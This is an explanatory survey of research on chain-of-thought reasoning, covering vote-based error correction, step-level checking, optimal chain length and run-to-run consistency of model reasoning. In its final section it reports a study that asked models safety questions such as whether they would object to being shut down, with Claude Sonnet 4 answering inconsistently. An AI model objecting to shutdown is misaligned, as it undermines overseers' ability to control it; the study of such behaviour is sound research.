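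To see what voting does to the error rate, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies are the same. Every sequence of votes in which the right reply wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one wins, with each vote reversed. The winning reply has k more votes than the other, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio applies to every such pair, so the right reply wins with probability

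1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task of s steps, the chance that every vote goes the right way is the chance that a single vote does, raised to the power s. With a step accuracy of 99%, a margin of three votes gives a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and a margin of four gives 99%. If wrong replies differ from one another, the right reply wins more easily.

The vote margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a step accuracy of 99%, making a task a thousand times as long raises the margin by about one and a half votes. The total number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. If each call had to carry out m steps instead of one, two replies would agree only if they matched on all m, and the number of calls would grow exponentially with m. Very small steps are therefore an advantage for this kind of voting,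 even though there are more of them.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and a margin of three. The model solved the 20-disk puzzle with no errors.

The formula assumes that the right reply is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and that different calls make mistakes independently. The researchers found that some steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit errors shared across calls, they discarded replies that were very long or had the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. They warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

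### When the votes agree on the wrong move

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that this happens in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has n red pieces at one end, n blue pieces at the other and one empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap places, and a piece can move by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over a piece of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. The models again received a strategy and carried out the moves in separate calls.

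In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on such a step more likely. If the right reply has a probability of 40% and all the wrong replies are the same, the voting formula gives the right reply a 23% chance of winning when the winner must lead by three votes, and a 2% chance when it must lead by ten. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives that when voters share a source of error, the chance of a wrong majority does not fall to zero, however many voters there are.

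Most errors came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to lose one red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

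The hard steps were largely different for different models, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. A vote among several models might overcome some of it.

The paper's own method, LEAD, keeps more context. The model first makes several independent predictions of the next move, and the system accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row from the current position and again from the position one move earlier. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and counts the remaining predictions for the current move as votes until one option leads by three.

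This works because a step may be hard for a model only when the model has to start there. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the n = 15 puzzle right 50% of the time when the sequence began at that step, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. Writing the earlier moves correctly helped the model get later ones right, which is the reverse of the self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues found after errors.

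| Model | n | Moves | Solved with isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
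| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 255 moves but solved the one with 288 moves 96% of the time. The compounding formula cannot produce this pattern, because it gives a longer chain a lower chance of success. Success here depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong.

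LEAD did worse than simple voting in one case, Qwen at n = 14, and it uses far more tokens. For o4-mini at n = 13, it used about 7.0 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. In the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the first-round predictions too often agreed on a wrong move, so the researchers raised the number of predictions in that round to 70.

### Keeping results that pass a check

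A system that can check its steps can keep the results that pass and repeat only the ones that fail. Without checks, a 50-step chain with 90% accuracy per step is entirely correct about once in 194 attempts. With a perfect check after each step, the system could finish the same chain in about 56 single-step attempts.

Real checks make mistakes, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the consequences. In the procedure it studies, the model attempts each step up to R times, and the system keeps the first result that a check accepts. If the check rejects all R attempts at a step, the system gives up on the whole task.

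Suppose an attempt is right 60% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. In a single attempt, the check accepts a right result 54% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time, so about 7% of accepted results are wrong. If the system allows up to ten attempts, the chance that the check accepts a result rises from 58% to more than 99.9%. The share of accepted results that are wrong stays at 7%, because each new attempt is as likely to be right, and the check as likely to make a mistake, as before.

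More retries therefore prevent the system from running out of attempts, but they do not make accepted results more accurate. That requires a better check or better attempts. Unlike adding retries, raising the vote margin in MAKER makes the check on each reply stricter.

Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt at any step, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong, in both cases as long as all earlier results are correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of completing N steps with every kept result correct is at least

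[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In the worst case, the chance equals this bound. As R grows, ρᴿ approaches zero and the bound approaches (1 − α)ᴺ. This is the compounding formula again, with the accuracy of accepted results in place of the model's step accuracy. In the example where 7% of accepted results are wrong, the bound for 100 steps would be less than 0.1%. For the bound to reach 95% over 100 steps, at most about one in 1,950 accepted results can be wrong.

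Liu and colleagues give an example that meets this standard. Their system has 100 steps and allows up to 12 attempts at each. If half of all attempts are rejected and one in every 5,000 accepted results is wrong, the chance of success is above 95.6%. The system allows 1,200 attempts in total but needs fewer than 200 on average. The 95.6% figure leaves out chains that succeed because a later step repairs an accepted error, so a real system may do better.

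Their experiments show how much the value of a retry depends on the task, though they do not test the bound. The researchers gave eight reasoning models arithmetic problems in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each. When adding three-digit numbers in base 7, the smallest model got 8% of problems right on the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. A perfect check could have picked out those right answers. When multiplying numbers of seven or more digits in base 7, the same model never produced a right answer, so a check would have had no right answer to pick out.

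## How many steps give the fewest errors

Errors compound across steps, so splitting a step further stops helping once the new steps are hardly easier than the one they replace. Each problem may therefore have a best number of steps, and researchers have tried to work out what that number depends on.

### Adding up a list in larger and smaller steps

*When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. The best number of steps was higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models. The preprint (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

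In the main experiment, small networks add up lists of numbers. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 takes six additions, which a network can do in six steps of one addition or two steps of three. After each step, the network writes out what remains, such as 10 + 5 + 6 + 7 after a first step of three additions. The researchers trained the networks on solutions of different lengths and could then specify how many additions to do per step, so a solution's length did not depend on how well the attempt was going.

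The next table gives one network's results on lists with 24 additions. The last column gives the error rate per step, calculated from each accuracy with the compounding formula.

| Steps | Additions per step | Right answers | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% |

Here, the implied error rate was twice as high for a step with one addition as for a step with five, even though the smaller step should be easier. If the small steps had been as reliable as the large ones, the network would have got 82% of the 24-step sums right. The small steps may have been less reliable because every step also has to copy the rest of the list, and that work doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of additions. In other runs, accuracy fell when there were too few steps, because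 each one was too hard.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on hard competition mathematics, drawing 60 solutions of varied length for each of 30 questions. Accuracy was highest at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. In a separate set of 100 questions, accuracy tended to peak at more steps on the questions the smallest model got wrong most often.

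For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. This is probably an overestimate, because sixty solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each, and the highest score is then partly due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards the best length without anyone specifying that length. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a network for right answers to the 24-addition sums, it produced the five-step solutions more and more often. A Qwen2.5 model trained similarly on programming problems wrote shorter answers as its accuracy rose. R1-Zero's chains grew longer during such training, which fits the theory if they started out shorter than their best length.

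Choosing the length of the training solutions well can make up for a smaller network. A six-layer network trained only on solutions of the best length outperformed a nine-layer network trained on a mixture of lengths.

### A fixed cost for every step

Wu and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a short formula. At each of N steps, the model must first pick out the right part of the sum, which fails with probability σ. It must then calculate the result. For a task with T additions, each step contains T/N of them, and the chance of a wrong result is T/(NM), where M measures the model's ability. The chance of a right answer is

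A(N) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ,

where α is a constant that does not depend on N.

Suppose that T and M are both 24, σ is 2% and α is 1. Two steps give an accuracy of 24%, six give 30%, and 24 give 22%. These accuracies are far lower than the trained network's, but they follow the same pattern, rising and then falling as the number of steps increases.

The fall comes entirely from σ. If the model always picked out the right part of the sum, accuracy would be 25% with two steps, 33% with six and 36% with 24, rising towards 37% with more steps. Halving the size of a step halves its calculation error in this model, so smaller steps lower accuracy only because each extra step adds another chance of choosing the wrong thing to calculate.

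The best number of steps is roughly T/(M√(2σ)) when σ is small; the exact formula uses the Lambert W function. In the example, the best whole number is six. Doubling the model's ability to 48 lowers it to three. Doubling the number of additions to 48, which is assumed to double σ too, raises it to eight. Each step then contains six additions instead of four, so the harder task needs larger steps as well as more of them. The small networks showed this pattern too.

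### Choosing among many possible answers

A second theory starts from the number of options at each step. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat a question as a choice among m possible answers. The model has learned from D examples, and its inputs have intrinsic dimension d, meaning they vary in d independent ways.

The derivation combines two effects of adding options:

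1. Each option has D/m examples, so with more options the examples of any one option lie further apart. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest example with the same answer grows as (m/D)^(1/d).
2. More options have to share the same space, so the regions belonging to different answers lie closer together. The model's probabilities must therefore change more quickly from one input to the next, at a rate that grows at least as m^(1/d).

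The error is at most this rate times this distance. If the rate grows no faster than it has to, the error is at most proportional to

m^(2/d) D^(−1/d).

To test the formula, the researchers trained an image classifier with different numbers of categories. Its error grew as the number of categories raised to the power 0.31, which implies a dimension of about 6.5, below an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5 for the same images. When they grouped the images at random, the error hardly depended on the number of categories. The theory assumes that similar inputs belong together, and random groups break that assumption.

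A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones. If every chain ends at a different answer, the number of possible answers is the product of the numbers of options at each step. But the chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

With d = 4, the error of a choice grows as the square root of the number of options. The next table compares ways of reaching one of 10,000 answers. The errors are relative because they leave out a common factor that depends on the training data.

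| Method | Calculation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | √10,000 | 100 |
| Two steps with 100 options each | 2 × √100 | 20 |
| Four steps with 10 options each | 4 × √10 | 12.6 |
| Steps with two options each | 13.3 × √2 | 18.8 |

When terms have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are equal, so every step should offer the same number of options. Steps with 2, 5, 10 and 100 options also distinguish 10,000 answers, but their total error is 16.8. In an experiment with artificial tasks, small transformers also made the fewest errors when every step had the same number of options.

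The best number of options follows from the total. Reaching N answers through choices among m options takes ln N / ln m steps, so the total error is proportional to

(ln N / ln m) × m^(2/d).

The error is smallest when each step has m = e^(d/2) options, which takes (2/d) ln N steps to choose among N answers. For d = 4 and N = 10,000, that means about 7.4 options per step and 4.6 steps, with a relative error of 12.5. Four steps with ten options each are therefore nearly optimal.

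When there are few possible answers, splitting a problem into steps increases the error. With four possible answers, the relative error is 2 for a direct answer and 2.8 for two yes-or-no steps. Two equal steps have the same error as a direct answer when there are 16 possible answers.

Nadgir and colleagues also consider chains that are longer than necessary because several paths lead to the same answer. Stretching a chain to r times its length reduces the effective number of options per step from m to m^(1/r). This reduces errors only if the original steps had more than e^(d/2) options, and only until the chain reaches the best length. In a two-layer transformer trained on three-step tasks, longer chains likewise increased errors when each step had few options and reduced them when each step had many.

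A more able model captures more of the ways inputs vary, which raises d and lowers the best number of steps. Wu and colleagues also found that more able models do best with fewer steps. The two theories differ about difficulty. Inputs that vary in more ways are harder to learn from, but raising d from 4 to 8 cuts the best number of steps for 10,000 answers from 4.6 to 2.3. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that a difficult problem doesn't necessarily need a long chain.

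### How far the theory applies to real models

The comparison between steps and direct answers depends on the upper bounds being close to the true errors. If the true error of a direct answer is far below its bound, steps may have a much smaller advantage or none.

This theory, like the formula for addition, gives a best length only because every step adds some error, however easy it is. A step with only one option can't go wrong, but m^(2/d) still gives it a relative error of 1. If we subtract 1 from every step's error, there is no longer a best length, and the smallest steps always give the lowest total error. For 10,000 answers, the total falls to 8.6 for ten-way steps and 5.5 for yes-or-no steps. The transformers that did worse with longer chains are evidence that even easy steps do add some error.

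The theory also assumes that the model can identify the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them. This assumption fits arithmetic better than it does finding an unfamiliar split, such as writing 8,051 as 90² − 7².

Nadgir and colleagues varied the instructions they gave real models so that the models reasoned at different lengths. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on two sets of mathematics problems. For DeepSeek-V3, the researchers used problems from a harder competition and divided them into four groups by average solution length, choosing the boundaries that gave the clearest signal. Even so, the group with the longest solutions had no clear best length. The researchers write that these tests "do not definitively prove" that a best length exists.

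There can be a best number of steps even when the model isn't choosing among options. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that refines its answer by repeatedly applying the same learned operation. If training has left a systematic error in that operation, the first repetitions improve the answer and later ones amplify the error. The best number of repetitions grows without limit as the model approaches the point where training removes that error.

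### Does attention wear thin?

The simplest version of the addition formula assumes that every step in a chain is equally reliable. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that when a model must keep track of an exact state, later steps fail more often than earlier ones, even if they are no harder. It attributes this to the model's attention, which spreads over more text as the chain grows and focuses less sharply on the current state.

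The main test in *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items to rearrange into a target order by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate at step k is 0.02 + 0.001k, which is 2.1% at the first step and 4% at the twentieth. The chance of a flawless chain of k steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02k − 0.0005k²).

Accuracy falls to one half at about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2% per step, that would take about 35 steps. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% on puzzles that need between 19 and 31 moves. The researchers call this point the deterministic horizon.

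They then tried to distinguish their explanation, that attention is the limit, from the alternative that models fail because they write chains of the wrong length. They reasoned that correcting the length should help a lot if the alternative is right, but only a little if attention is the limit. On puzzles that need more than 20 moves, asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and telling the models the right number of moves raised it by 5.7 points on average. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. By comparison, giving the models a program that solves the puzzle raised their accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

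The test does not clearly favour the attention explanation. The researchers worked out the rival explanation's predictions themselves, and Wu and colleagues made no numerical predictions. One of the thresholds was a gain of at least 5 points, which the models reached when told the right number of moves. The training result comes from a single small model. Under the addition formula, even a chain of the best length can fail. In the worked example, doubling the number of additions lowers accuracy at the best length from 30% to 7%.

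The direct evidence about attention is also limited. In five models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both change as puzzles get longer. This spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. The researchers attribute the rest to weaker attention to the important parts of the text, but they did not measure this.

The evidence that error rates rise is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Models also became less accurate on individual turns as the running-sum task went on, and the smallest steps in the 24-addition experiment had the highest implied error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* presents its explanation as an addition to the one based on step difficulty. Step difficulty may matter most in short chains and attention in long ones.

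### Which kind of difficulty calls for a longer chain

A task can be difficult in several ways, and only some of them seem to call for more reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) defines a model's critical length on a task as the number of tokens at which its accuracy is highest. The researchers varied two features of ten tasks, including one like the cup-shuffling game. In that task, the number of swaps determines how many updates the model must make in sequence, and the number of objects determines how many different situations it might have to represent.

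Critical length rose with the number of sequential updates, with an average correlation of 0.80 across eleven models. Its average correlation with the number of situations was only 0.23, ranging from −0.88 to 0.84 between models. These results fit the idea that written steps mainly let a model do more serial work. They fit less well with the idea that the best length depends on the number of possible answers, though that number is not the same as the number of situations.

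Reasoning models had longer critical lengths than ordinary ones, so more capable models don't always do best with shorter chains. When Wu and colleagues compared different sizes of Qwen2.5, the more capable models did do best with shorter chains.

Lee and colleagues used the two features to predict the critical length for new problems and discarded answers of other lengths. This raised accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues grouped a model's answers by length and counted votes only from the three groups whose answers agreed most. This beat an ordinary majority vote on 100 difficult science questions. Both methods show that an answer's length helps predict whether it is right, but they would work even if length itself did not affect accuracy.

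### Hard questions draw long chains

Suppose a model writes about 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and writes about 2,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 40% of them right. Across all the questions, its long chains are much less accurate than its short ones, even if shortening a chain would never improve its accuracy.

Several studies found this link between difficulty and length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) had to correct for length before it could compare a model's internal states on easy and hard problems. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found the same rise and fall in accuracy in a small model that checks factual claims, but attributed it to harder claims producing longer chains. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that many studies have found this pattern and that wrong answers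 often have longer chains than right ones. Those observations alone can't establish that length causes the errors.

The same link can also hide a benefit. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examined models that sometimes reasoned at length when asked only for an answer, and did so more often on harder questions. On one set of mathematics problems, these long answers were right only 38.0% of the time, but when the models had to answer the same questions at once, they were right 17.7% of the time.

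*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models' several attempts at the same question, so that differences between questions would not affect the comparison. On mathematics problems, choosing the shortest reasoning chain instead of a random one raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. Across all the paper's tests, choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

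*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compared each chain's length with that of other chains for the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model sometimes solved. On these, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct chain. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones.

Even these comparisons don't establish that extra steps cause errors, because an attempt may grow long when it is already going wrong. In that case, cutting the chain short would not correct the answer.

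But some long chains do lose a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that stopping each chain at the first point where it led to the right answer would have given higher accuracy than letting it finish. That accuracy is an upper limit, since nobody can identify that point without knowing the answer.

### What the extra words contain

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tries to separate the effect of a chain's length from that of the question's difficulty. Wang and Reid sampled many attempts from each of 25 models and paired attempts that solved the same question with the same plan, where one was at least 50% longer than the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden from it.

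Before the matching, longer chains looked harmful. For one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. Among matched pairs, the effect almost disappeared. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the longer chains of 13 reasoning models were on average 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones. For DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output, the longer chains were 1.9 points more accurate.

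The researchers also found that restating or elaborating earlier steps did not affect whether the longer chain did better, but checking did. In the distilled models, for example, the longer chain was more likely to do better if the model tested a result by putting it back into the problem. In another of their experiments, padding short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning gave almost none of the benefit of a detailed solution of similar length.

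These results concern how many words a model uses for a given plan. They do not test the trade-off in the addition experiment, where the plan itself had more, smaller steps. They also leave out attempts in which the model changes plan halfway, where long reasoning may help or hurt most.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, a study of ten reasoning models by Feng, Kempe and colleagues, found that chains with less review were generally more accurate, according to arxiviq. This is consistent with the matched pairs, because a model may review its work more when it has already made a mistake, and the review may still improve its chances of a correct answer.

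Even if padding is useless, a chain can be too short. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) asked models to shorten their reasoning in different ways and found that accuracy depended mainly on its length, not on how it was shortened. Each question had a fairly sharp minimum number of tokens, below which the model failed. A chain needs enough tokens to state the results that later steps use, and extra words help only if they carry out part of the reasoning.

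How the steps are organised also matters. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models to find the shortest route through a network. Longer solutions that followed a systematic procedure kept their advantage even when the researchers added redundant steps to make the compared solutions equally long.

A weaker model may need smaller steps, but training it on long chains of thought can make it worse. *Through the Valley* (2025) trained small models on 8,000 such chains, and some lost up to 75% of their original performance, which the paper attributes to accumulated errors. Some very small models did not regain their original performance even after training on 220,000 examples.

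## What it means for a reasoning path to be predictable

The fourth premise is that splitting a problem makes the reasoning path vary less from run to run. This is separate from accuracy, because a chain of thought can have the best possible length and still come out differently every time the model writes one. Whether the premise is true depends on what "predictable" means, since a model can be highly predictable in one sense and hardly predictable in another.

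### Four senses of "predictable"

Suppose a model works out 47 × 36 in many separate runs. Its reasoning could be predictable in any of four senses:

1. The next token is nearly certain. After writing "47 × 30 =", the model gives almost all the probability to 1,410.
2. The runs take the same path. Each one splits the problem in the same way and writes the same steps.
3. The runs reach the same answer, whether or not it is right.
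4. An observer can forecast success. Someone who reads the chain without knowing the product can tell whether the answer is probably right.

A model that is almost certain of every token can still write many different chains of reasoning, because small uncertainties add up over a long text. Different chains can also lead to the same answer. Consistency does not show that an answer is correct, because a model can take the same path to the same wrong answer every time.

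### How small uncertainties add up

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when the outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin toss, and two bits for a choice among four equally likely options. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options.

The entropy of a whole text follows from the entropies of its tokens by the chain rule:

H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

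Each term on the right is the uncertainty about one token given all the tokens before it, averaged over the texts the model might have written up to that point.

If a model guesses at random among four possible answers to a question, its answer has an entropy of 2 bits. Suppose it first writes a chain of 200 tokens, with an average entropy of 0.05 bits per token. The chain then has an entropy of 10 bits, as much as a choice among 1,024 equally likely paths. The path as a whole is therefore far less predictable than the guess, even though each token is far more predictable. If all the paths lead to the same answer, the answer itself has zero entropy.

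A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.05 bits if the likelier one has a probability of about 99.4%. A path of 200 such choices has a total entropy of 10 bits. The model would write its most likely path in about a third of its runs, and two runs would match word for word about 11% of the time. If ten of the choices instead had two equally likely options and the other 190 were certain, the total would also be 10 bits, but two runs would match only one time in 1,024.

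This total does not depend on where a researcher draws the boundaries between steps. Dividing the same text into 20 steps instead of 10 halves the average entropy of a step but leaves the path as uncertain as before. The path becomes more predictable only if the model writes something different, with fewer choices or with choices that more strongly favor one option.

When the answer is simply the end of the path, the chain rule also gives

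H(path) = H(answer) + H(path | answer).

The last term is the variety among routes to the same answer. A path entropy of 10 bits could be 2 bits of uncertainty about the answer and 8 bits of variety among routes, or all 10 bits could be variety among routes.

Nadgir and colleagues built a task in which a model's answer can be predictable even when its reasoning path is not. They trained small transformers to work out whether a given variable was true or false, in puzzles where several chains of deductions led to the same variable, and showed the networks each valid chain equally often. If there are two valid chains, a network that has learned the task perfectly chooses between them at random, so its path has an entropy of one bit, although both paths lead to the same answer.

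### How certain a model is of the next token

Nadgir and colleagues also measured Qwen3-32B's next-token entropy on 4,407 solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The average entropy was about a tenth of that on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they prompted the model to output only the answer, the entropy of its first token was about the same as on WikiText. The next token in a correct solution was therefore much more predictable than the first token of a direct answer.

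However, people wrote these solutions, so the model was reading correct work rather than choosing its own path. A chain that the model writes itself may contain mistakes, which can make further mistakes more likely. The model may also have seen some of the solutions before. The test portion of GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so at least 3,088 of the solutions must come from the portion intended for training.

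If the figures did apply to a model's own chains, they would mean that breaking a problem into steps makes individual tokens more predictable but the whole path less so. If the tokens in a 100-token solution average a tenth of the entropy of a direct answer's first token, the whole solution has ten times the entropy of that first token.

### How often runs take the same path

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two sets, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA tasks require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests.

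The researchers measured how similar the runs were in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other also considers the order. For example, a run with the sequence "search, read, calculate" has the same mix of actions as one with "read, search, calculate", but in a different order. The agents' runs were substantially more alike in their mix of actions than in the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when".

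Random sampling doesn't fully explain the differences. The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except the reasoning models, which did not offer that setting. At zero, only small sources of variation remain, such as rounding. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger, more capable ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways.

These are sequences of actions rather than written steps, but they agree with the calculation from the chain rule. If "predictable" means that different runs take the same path, the premise has little support. This matters to someone who has to audit how an agent handled a refund, because they need it to follow the same procedure each time, but not to someone who only wants the product of two numbers.

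### Splitting error into bias and variance

Rabanser and colleagues also scored how consistently each agent succeeded or failed. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. All the models scored low, and the newest models did not reliably score higher on both sets of tasks.

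An agent that fails in two runs out of five might make the same mistake both times or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish these cases by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The average here is over many runs of one trained model on the same question, whereas in statistics it is usually over many separately trained versions of a model.

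For a question with options A, B, C and D, a list of four probabilities can represent a model's answer, so a plain answer of A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The next table shows examples in which A is the right answer.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
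|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 60%, the rest spread evenly over B, C and D | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

Error-incoherence is a share of the error, not a measure of its size. The model in the last row is nearly always right, yet it has the highest error-incoherence because its rare mistakes differ from its usual answer. The model in the first row is never right and has an error-incoherence of zero. The measure also depends only on the final answers, so runs that reach the same answer by different routes count as fully consistent.

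For multiple-choice questions, the main results use KL divergence instead of squared distance to measure how far apart the probabilities are. Both measures gave the same overall pattern.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which reason before answering. The tasks included GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes reported problems in real software and automatic tests check the result. The researchers also asked safety questions, such as whether the model would object to being shut down.

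The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. The commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of a single choice, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing them all.

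The researchers then grouped the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning or, for SWE-bench, by the number of actions. Error-incoherence rose with length in every case. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run, though they chose this example because it was among the most variable.

The LessWrong forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this kind of grouping does not settle the conclusion. Harder questions lead to longer chains of reasoning, so sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

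Their second comparison avoids much of this problem. For each question, they split the runs at the median amount of reasoning. The longer and shorter runs had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer ones. On SWE-bench, the same difference appeared between attempts with more actions and those with fewer.

The second and third rows of the table show how this can happen. Both models are right 60% of the time, but one always makes the same mistake and the other makes several different ones. At equal accuracy, the longer runs made less consistent mistakes. Length may not have caused the inconsistency, since a model that is already switching between answers may also write more.

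To study repeated steps of the same form, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in many small moves. Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. Larger networks had lower errors, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

The effect of size was less clear in language models. As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. Error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that rise was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

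### Larger budgets and averaged answers

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much they may write before answering. On GPQA, raising it improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. When the setting was held fixed, longer runs had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, and this difference was much larger than the reduction from raising the setting.

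Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the reasoning. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence, but on MMLU, models that wrote "Wait" more often on a question were less consistent. The word may mark hesitation as much as successful correction.

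Averaging several runs reduced variance much more. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, while bias stayed the same.

For the model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, averaging four runs cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.12, and error-incoherence falls from 60% to 27%. With 32 runs, error-incoherence falls to about 4%. Averaging doesn't reduce the error of a model that always answers B. It is also hard to use when a run changes something in the outside world, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and start again from the same point.

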